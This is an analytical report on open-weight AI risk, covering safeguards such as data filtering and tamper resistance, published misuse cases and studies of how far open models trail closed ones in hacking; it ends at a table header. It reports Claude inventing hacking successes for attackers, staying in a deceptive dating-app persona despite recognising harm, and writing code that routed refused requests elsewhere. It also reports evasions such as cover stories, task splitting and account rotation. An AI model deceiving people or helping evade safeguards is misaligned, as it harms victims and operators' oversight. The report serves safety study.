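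Training for tamper resistance is meant to prepare a model for this. The developer simulates an attack during training, for example by altering the model's internal numbers in the way that best brings out the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave safely anyway. When O'Brien and colleagues combined such a method with circuit breaking, the result held up better against some hostile prompts but was otherwise about the same. They left out another well-known method because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

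Casper, who works on such methods, said in his talk that the best of them usually withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. This is a very low barrier because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone who can run a hundred steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run many more.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the data before training, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model that material instead of uncovering knowledge it already has.

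O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, ran the best-known test of this idea. They wanted a model without the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. In the stricter version, they removed all of these documents, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, they used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

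The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the filters and one without. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a harder format that never shows the model the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no net loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but warned that removing so much text might affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

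In the main tampering test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the kind of text that the filters had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia had defeated the circuit-breaking defence but did not affect the filtered models.

In absolute terms this is still not much, as O'Brien and colleagues admit. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and running it for longer would have cost little. The researchers think the text is harder to get than the computing power. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This argument is strongest for an amateur acting alone, who wouldn't know which papers to collect. An expert would know, but would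 also have less need of the model. But an expert could retrain the model and give it to amateurs, and filtering can only make that slower and more expensive.

Filtering training data also works against some kinds of harm and not others. Other teams have filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can only get from a small share of its training documents. A tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts, so removing documents doesn't prevent it.

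### Finer filters and active suppression

Filtering whole documents is crude because one document can mix dangerous and harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead. The models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the experiments tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, although some researchers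 had feared that a model ignorant of a subject couldn't learn to refuse questions about it.

Developers can do more than filter the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false information about biological threats to it, without success. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had better results with a simpler method in *DETER*. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. To test this, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

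| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 521 million | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 180,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning (RMU) | 170,000 | 160,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 1,580,000 | 2,090,000 |

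Suppression increased the effort needed for recovery threefold in the smallest model and twentyfold in the largest. Unlearning added little at any size. In the first row, training on 100,000 tokens undid the filter, which looks alarming because filtering in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million.

The two experiments measured different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, long before it can answer difficult questions about their content. The models here were also at most about a seventh the size of those in the other experiment. The number of tokens a safeguard withstands therefore means little without knowing what counted as breaking it. By this measure, even the best result is modest, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the data the largest model was originally trained on.

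It's hard to predict how well filtering would work in a frontier model. Both of these studies found that their methods became more effective as models grew, but Kimi K3 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the largest model in either. Filtering might instead become less effective at larger scales. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that larger models learn more from each example, so a few documents that slip past the filter could be enough to teach a dangerous skill. Labelling all the data accurately is expensive, and Casper and colleagues note that a developer may not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a long training run. They also cite a study that found the filtering used for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss ineffective. They suspect that the details of the method matter a lot, but developers publish too little about their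 filters for anyone to be sure.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still use them if a user pastes a paper into the conversation or connects the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions drawn from the summaries of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking did badly even with the summary, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

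O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search engine can supply the dangerous facts, the model adds little, because the user could have looked them up without it. That seems right for a single fact, but the argument is less convincing when the user needs help understanding and combining 20 papers, which is the sort of work people use these models for.

The same weakness can be useful in a closed model. The host could run a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a restricted library only for approved researchers. A developer that publishes the weights can't do this because it doesn't control what people give the model to read.

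### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

The knowledge that matters most for biological weapons is fairly specialised, so a model can do without most of it and still write software, summarise contracts or teach school biology. Hacking knowledge is harder to separate, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding whether the goal is to repair the program or break into it. A developer that removed everything an intruder could learn from would also remove much of what makes the model a good programmer. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit such closely intertwined abilities.

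Hacking tasks also tend to supply information the model can use. In ExploitBench, the model receives the flawed program and the patch that repairs it, and it can try something, see the result and try again. Under these conditions, a model with strong general coding skills may not need to remember much about attacks, so gaps in its training data would limit it less than they would in biology.

The second premise is therefore better supported for hacking than for biology. For hacking, no published method comes close to replacing a host's controls. For biology, an open model trained on well-filtered data might deny an amateur much of the help that a host would otherwise have to block, although nobody has shown this for a model near the frontier. Filtering also withholds the knowledge from everyone else, including vaccine researchers.

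### Keeping dangerous knowledge in separate parts

A developer could avoid that drawback by training one filtered model for the public and one complete model for approved users, but training a frontier model twice is extremely expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to produce both models from one training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, a technology company that carried out the research with Anthropic.

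The GRAM method adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, the virology neurons always learn from it, while the rest of the network learns from only some of these texts. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the virology neurons. Deleting them later removes that knowledge and leaves the rest of the model largely intact.

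The team tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Deleting a module weakened the model in that subject about as much as filtering would have, and general performance hardly changed. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run produced 16 versions. The researchers then fine-tuned the reduced models on about half a million tokens from the deleted subjects. The models resisted this about as well as filtered ones, while the same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method. Results were similar at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

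GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are incomplete. When the team labelled only half the training data, the filtered model still learned the forbidden subjects about as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts.

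The developer would have to delete the modules before publishing the weights, since anyone who received them could switch them back on. It could still offer the complete model to approved users through its own interface. Attackers with the published weights would be in roughly the same position as with a filtered model, and Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attack than theirs would recover some of the missing knowledge.

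The cybersecurity results are weaker evidence than they look. The team trained the module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted more such papers, not whether it could break into computer systems. A model could do worse on that measure and still be good at finding flaws in code. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The company hasn't used GRAM in any Claude product and isn't sure it ever will.

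### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks and fingerprints might help investigators after someone has misused a model, but they don't prevent the misuse. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's text or images that shows they came from an AI. A developer can try to train the pattern into the weights so that downloaded copies produce it too. Tse and colleagues write that users can remove built-in watermarks by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how it runs. Watermarks may still help to identify material from people who don't need to hide its origin, but someone running a disinformation campaign would have good reason to remove them.

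A fingerprint identifies the model itself. Developers could mark individual copies of the weights, or investigators could compare an unknown model with published ones to work out which it came from. Casper lists both among the methods that need more research. If the police found a hacking tool built on an altered open model, they could use a reliable fingerprint to trace the model to its original release and perhaps to whoever altered it. The developer could then consider this finding before publishing its next model.

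## Recorded misuse of hosted and downloaded models

The third premise is that a host's measures prevent a meaningful share of serious misuse. Tests show which safeguards people can break, but not how people have misused the models in practice. Evidence of that comes mainly from AI companies, which publish reports on some of the accounts they ban. A few more cases are public because someone else found traces the attackers left.

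### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

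The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs. A person chose a target, and the group's software divided the attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to be testing defences for security firms. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

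Some security researchers outside Anthropic doubted this account because the agents they had tried were much less effective. The company also found that Claude exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

The operators' cover story got around Claude's refusal training, but their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and alerting victims and authorities. The bans came too late for the organisations already breached. The group had also apparently given other teams its access to those organisations' systems, which banning Claude accounts does not revoke. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so nobody outside the company can judge how quickly its monitoring worked.

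### Break-ins that came to light by other routes

Another attacker broke into a server, used it to run Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and accidentally left behind the logs of more than 1,000 sessions. The server's operator found the logs and passed them on for investigation, according to it-daily's *AI agent–driven attack campaign*. Security researchers at OALABS analysed them and found that he had breached at least 14 companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that his instructions were often vague and showed little skill. Claude filled the gaps by researching exposed services, writing exploit code and checking that it worked.

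The safeguards did little to slow an unskilled man through 14 break-ins. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports nine policy-violation notices from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from GPT-5.2-Codex. Even if each notice came in a different session, about 99% of the sessions ran without one, though many of the attacker's sessions may have contained nothing that looked criminal on its own. Yet Claude raised several notices when OALABS was building a tool to analyse the logs. Both models are older than Fable 5, which has stricter security classifiers, so newer safeguards might have done better.

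The security firm Gambit Security uncovered a larger case. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican Records* describes how one person used the two products to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic or OpenAI may have flagged some of this activity at the time, but the theft still happened. Cases found by outsiders are a useful check on the companies' own reports, which can't include attacks the companies never noticed.

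### Biology research that might support weapons

Misuse is harder to define in biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm, and it withholds their names and countries.

The most revealing investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find changes that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can help vaccine developers but can also produce a more dangerous virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute.

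Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised the scientists' locations and connected through a service that doesn't retain prompts and answers. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told other AI companies and governments.

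In another case, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that they mostly helped with clerical parts of data analysis and planning. The safeguards thus reduced the quality of the help without driving the user away, a partial success that a count of blocked attacks would miss.

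The safeguards had less effect in the other three cases. A customer of an unauthorised reseller got Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two researchers redesigning venoms and toxins also worked largely unhindered, because the classifier covers known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects and the researchers' compounds were new. Anthropic banned both for using Claude from unsupported regions.

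A search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably tell good intentions from bad ones in this field, and that companies should offer the strongest biological capabilities only to verified users. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so this recommendation serves its commercial interest, but it is also admitting a weakness in its own product. These cases show that scientists whose work could be dangerous want frontier models enough to evade controls, but not that the controls prevented a weapon or that anyone was developing one.

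### What monitoring prevented

A company's monitoring may interrupt a crime or only detect one that has already happened. Companies call both "disruption" in their reports. The table sorts some of Anthropic's other cases by how far each had progressed.

| Operation | Length or stage reported | Harm found |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | About three weeks of attacks using one stolen access key | A French retail chain compromised with that key, among many other thefts |
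| A French-speaking activist attacking political parties and media | A month, entirely on stolen keys | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Dating apps whose "people" were mostly Claude | Two weeks observed in April 2026 | Conversations with at least 25,000 people |
| A French advertising agency's fake newsrooms | About 70 sites and at least 8,913 articles | Little sign of real readers |
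| A commercial platform for profiling Iranians and people in the Gulf | Pilot stage | No sign that later stages reached real targets |

The last two cases are the best candidates for prevention. Anthropic says a social network usually sees a propaganda campaign only once its posts are circulating, while an AI company may see the campaign's operators choosing targets and writing the material. But propaganda campaigns often fail to find an audience anyway, so a ban may contribute little to their failure. State media reached the widest audiences because they already had listeners. Anthropic discovered one such operation, at a radio station in the Central African Republic, after a tip from outside investigators, and by then the station was broadcasting the material every day.

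The dating apps show a different limit. The operator's instructions looked like an ordinary request for a companion character, and no single conversation showed that customers were paying to talk to what they thought were real people. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a hacking group that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Google later saw the group send fraudulent messages to all of those accounts. It was able to connect the research with the attack and disable the group's own accounts, but only after the messages had gone out. Another group consulted Gemini about its intrusions several days a week. Gemini refused to build tools that broke Google's rules, though the group may have got them elsewhere.

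Some malware now sends requests to a model while it runs, so the model's host can intervene more directly. The program HONESTCUE asks Gemini for code that downloads and starts another program. The request contains nothing obviously malicious, so a classifier would probably let it through, but Google Threat Intelligence Group could still connect the requests to the malware. PROMPTSPY, a spying program for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions on where to tap. The group's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that Google disabled the accounts behind PROMPTSPY. The malware's developers had prepared for this by making the Gemini access keys on infected phones replaceable.

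These companies are reporting on themselves and choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked the most notable cases, not typical ones. Neither company gives the figures an outsider would need: how many operations it missed, how long the average one lasted, and how many victims there would have been without the ban. The reports do include some embarrassing failures. For example, Claude refused to write a Chinese police report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens as targets for control. An Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but got better results by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces.

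The third premise therefore has some support, though less than one might infer from the number of banned accounts. Hosts interrupt operations, push some users onto weaker models and warn victims, but nobody has shown what share of serious misuse this prevents.

### Where banned users go

A ban achieves less if the user returns. The operator of the platform for life scientists regained access to Claude within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Hackers whom Google Threat Intelligence Group links to China experimented with software that registers premium accounts automatically, and others pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI so that losing one would matter less.

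Users also move between companies. Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda operation because OpenAI had warned it about people who kept coming back after bans. The life scientists' platform sent more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse, and its developer wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Anthropic admits that Claude wrote much of the code for this after being told that the code would fix excessive refusals.

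Anthropic doesn't name the substitute models, so the case proves that misuse moved to models with weaker safeguards, but not that those models had open weights. In the clearest uses of local models in its report, people instead used Claude to build a system and a model of their own to run it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses a language model on the service's own premises to write dossiers on phone users. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped his design work but not the platform. A Chinese military researcher similarly used Claude to write and improve software for attacking air defences, and connected that software to a model on an internal network.

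In both projects the local model was good enough for the daily work, but the hosted one was more useful for the engineering. A developer that withholds its weights can slow the engineering if it notices the misuse in time, but it can't take back finished software. This problem also arises when no local model is involved. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had already built simulation tools that work offline.

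Statistics on bans can't show how common displacement is. A company may recognise a banned user who comes back, but if he doesn't, it can't tell whether he has gone to a competitor, downloaded a model or given up. The ban fully prevents misuse only if he has given up. If he moves to a weaker model, the ban still reduces the harm somewhat, as in the bird flu case, but that benefit shrinks as the free alternatives improve.

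### Why attackers still use hosted models

There is a criminal market for AI models that nobody monitors, probably because using a monitored model risks exposure. Xanthorox, a toolkit sold on underground forums, was advertised as a private, self-hosted AI that would write malware, ransomware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, connected by open-source software. Google disabled the accounts and projects behind it.

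The sellers evidently thought customers would pay for freedom from monitoring, but they didn't provide it. Google says this is because criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones instead. Criminals could have downloaded an open-weight model without developing anything, so quality and convenience must also have mattered, since using a hosted model takes only a laptop and an account.

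Some attackers use other people's accounts. They steal access keys from companies that pay for AI services, often by searching published apps and code for keys left there by mistake. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell the key, run attacks at the victim's expense, and hide among the victim's legitimate requests. Hiding this way weakens the identity checks and account histories that hosts depend on, because the account belongs to an honest customer. Demand for access is strong enough that criminals also defraud each other. One group sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed the buyers' requests to a different model and stole the buyers' Anthropic passwords.

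Attackers also favor hosted models because the safeguards often don't hinder them, as the OALABS logs show. Their preference is therefore ambiguous evidence for controlled access. Controlled access has value if attackers choose hosted models because they are better, since losing access would set them back, but the controls achieve little if attackers choose these models because the controls are easy to evade. Both reasons probably apply at present. The preference may also be out of date, because most of these cases began before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026.

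### Misuse of downloaded models

The best-documented harm from downloadable models involves images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It placed about two-thirds of them in the most severe category under British law. In 2023, before convincing video was easy to make, its analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. They examined about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 criminal.

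The Internet Watch Foundation's 2023 investigation found that offenders were adapting openly available image generators to produce child sexual abuse material and running them on their own computers. Some trained the models on pictures of real victims. Because offenders generated the images offline, the foundation learned of them only when people shared them. This is the clearest example of open weights causing serious, large-scale harm, and the harm doesn't depend on frontier capability. Withholding the next model's weights wouldn't disable the older generators that offenders already have.

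The IWF's totals include material made with hosted services, so they don't measure open-model misuse alone. Its analysts can often tell that a video is artificial without knowing which program made it. In January 2026 the IWF reported criminal images of children that appeared to come from Grok, xAI's hosted model.

A few malware programs have used language models. In July 2025, Ukraine's national cyber response team described LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian military hacking group APT28. LameHug sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, then ran the resulting commands on the victim's computer. But it reached the model through Hugging Face's interface, so a host could still have cut off its access.

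A month later the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which turned out to be a ransomware prototype by researchers at New York University. It appeared to be the first ransomware to use a local AI model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which wrote its attack code. PromptLock demonstrated a capability but had no known victims. Similarly, benchmark results such as CAISI's for GLM-5.2 help to predict misuse but aren't instances of it.

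For 2026, the Malian surveillance platform is better evidence of actual use, because a state service deployed it with a local model. A Russian team that Anthropic banned was also designing attack drones with a small onboard language model meant to decide when to attack, observe or return. The team tested the drones in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report an attack with them. Because the model runs on the drone, it can keep working after its designers lose all their accounts.

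### Why counting cases misleads

Published reports describe far more hacking with hosted language models than with downloaded ones. Hosted models may be misused more, but their misuse is also easier to detect, and that alone could produce the difference.

Suppose people commit 100 serious acts of misuse with hosted models and 100 with downloaded ones. Investigators discover 60% of the acts involving hosted models, because the hosts keep logs, and 5% of those involving downloaded models. The public record will then contain 60 hosted cases and five downloaded ones, which makes misuse of hosted models look 12 times as common when the true numbers are equal.

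Dividing the number of recorded cases by the share that investigators discover would give an estimate of the true number. Five recorded cases would imply 100 if investigators find 5% of cases, 500 if they find 1%, and ten if they find half. Nobody knows this share for downloaded models, so a short list of cases is poor evidence either that open models are safe or that there is widespread undetected misuse.

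The units also differ. Anthropic counts operations, each of which may involve a single hacker or a reseller with a dozen customers. The IWF counts images and videos, thousands of which could come from one offender. The people in Anthropic's biology cases may not have harmed anyone, whereas the companies breached in the OALABS logs were certainly harmed.

Investigators often can't tell which kind of model an attacker used. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported finding a program that could bypass the second login step in a popular server administration tool, through a flaw unknown to the vendor. Criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the program, partly because the code included textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It didn't think the model was Gemini,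 but it couldn't identify which model it was. Google helped the vendor deal with the flaw and may have prevented the attack, without access to the attackers' prompts. If the attackers used a downloaded model, this case is missing from the record of open-weight misuse, even though investigators discovered the planned attack.

A fairer comparison would use evidence that investigators can find regardless of who hosts the model, such as seized computers, logs on compromised servers and victims' own investigations. The OALABS and Mexican cases come closest to this, and in both the attackers used hosted models. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and security firms may be more inclined to publicise attacks that involve famous products. Police forces and incident-response companies could provide better evidence by recording which model they find in every case, including unpublicised ones.

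## How much risk an open release adds

The fourth premise is that the capability isn't already available without a host's controls. This has to be judged separately for each model, because a capability that only one company has in April may be free to download by August. Roughly that happened with hacking in 2026.

### Measuring the added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, which is the risk open models add compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. The paper tries the method out on two threats: searching software for security flaws automatically, and turning photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent. Its 25 authors worked at universities, civil-society groups and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face.

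The analyst first specifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, since finding flaws and writing malware are different tasks with different defences. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models. Hackers have used automated tools to search for flaws for years, and people were faking sexual images with Photoshop long before AI image generators existed. The third step is to describe the existing defences. Software companies run the same search tools on their own code and pay outsiders to report flaws, while social networks can take down images they know to be fake.

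The analyst waits until the fourth step to ask how much risk open models add. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find software flaws automatically. They also doubted that a closed model's host could reliably spot such use, because searching code for flaws is often legitimate work. Evidence was plentiful for sexual images. People could fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and share the tuned model, which took no skill to use, and this had already harmed people.

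The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could adapt. A model that finds flaws can also help to fix them, but nobody can recall an image generator that runs on a phone. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for flaw-finding and considerable for sexual images. The low estimate assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that stronger models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

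The team checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. This result reflects the quality of the evidence in 2024 more than the size of the risks. The method also doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

How much risk an open release adds depends on the baseline. A new open model may seem to add a lot compared with a search engine but little compared with last month's open model. Comparing it with a closed model requires judging how well the closed model's safeguards work. If an attacker can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for about $58, as FAR.AI estimated, an equally capable open model adds mainly privacy and a lower price. It would add much more if the only comparable closed model were as hard to jailbreak as Fable 5.

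### When small additions accumulate

A developer that compares each release only with the previous best can approve every step in a series that adds a great deal of risk overall. Suppose each new open model completes three percentage points more of a set of hacking tasks than the best existing one. Such tests often have error margins of several points, so its developer can honestly report no clear increase. Each model then becomes part of the baseline for the next, and after ten such releases, open models would complete 30 points more of the tasks.

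Tse and colleagues recommend baseline comparisons but accept this objection. They advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the release threshold. A developer can also set an absolute limit and withhold any model above it, whatever its rivals have published.

An absolute limit protects people only while every developer near the frontier observes it, including those in other countries. Once a rival has released a model above the limit, withholding another one doesn't take the capability out of circulation, and the cautious developer may lose users for little gain in safety. Marginal risk is therefore a fair measure of what one company's restraint would achieve, but a poor guide to what would happen if every company used marginal risk to decide what to release.

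### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied both kinds of test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers had usually reported how often an open model refused harmful requests, but this describes only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used the company's own training system to try to make the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

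OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who couldn't afford to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They removed the refusals from the larger gpt-oss model, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They didn't release either version.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

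The hacking version barely improved. Without hints, neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools or giving up on promising ideas, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on someone else's live network would probably attract attention.

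According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. An internal safety group concluded that they could not. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level, so OpenAI released the model.

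Of the two comparisons, the one with o3 tested absolute risk. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a lower score suggested that gpt-oss was too. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the hosted model. If o3's safeguards actually stopped most attackers, gpt-oss gave them more help than the difference in scores suggests, because they could use all of its knowledge but only some of o3's.

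OpenAI measured marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, which it tested as published, without the hostile training it gave gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues point out that this underestimates the other models' capabilities, so gpt-oss probably added even less risk than the scores imply. But the comparison also treated other companies' releases as given. gpt-oss looked acceptable because Chinese developers had already published strong models, and it then became part of the baseline for everyone else. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider absolute risk too, so that a series of releases doesn't bring open models to High without any one of them making a clear jump.

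Any such estimate can also become outdated. The team used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and it admits that better ones might have made the model more capable. People who downloaded gpt-oss can keep combining its weights with newer software, and may eventually produce a more dangerous version than any that exists now.

### How far open models trail

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. The institute's unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

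In one of two tests, UK AISI gave Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart or breaking weak encryption. The easiest tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest called for an expert with at least ten years' practice. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

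The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking even at release. The headline range of four to seven months therefore describes the best open model, and V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks.

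The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and actual costs may differ. Even so, comparing only success rates understates how much a cheap model helps anyone who can keep trying.

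Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven. On the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They also took full control of the target on about 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

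Kimi K3 thus advanced what open models could do but remained far below the closed frontier. That doesn't show how much risk it added, because the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. An attacker who chose a closed model over Kimi K3 would face those safeguards, and the test didn't measure how far he would get. The testers also built the simulated network with a route for the attacker and no defenders watching it.

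Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one general index. The best open models have trailed by an average of four months on this index since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index.

| Test | Open model | Lag |
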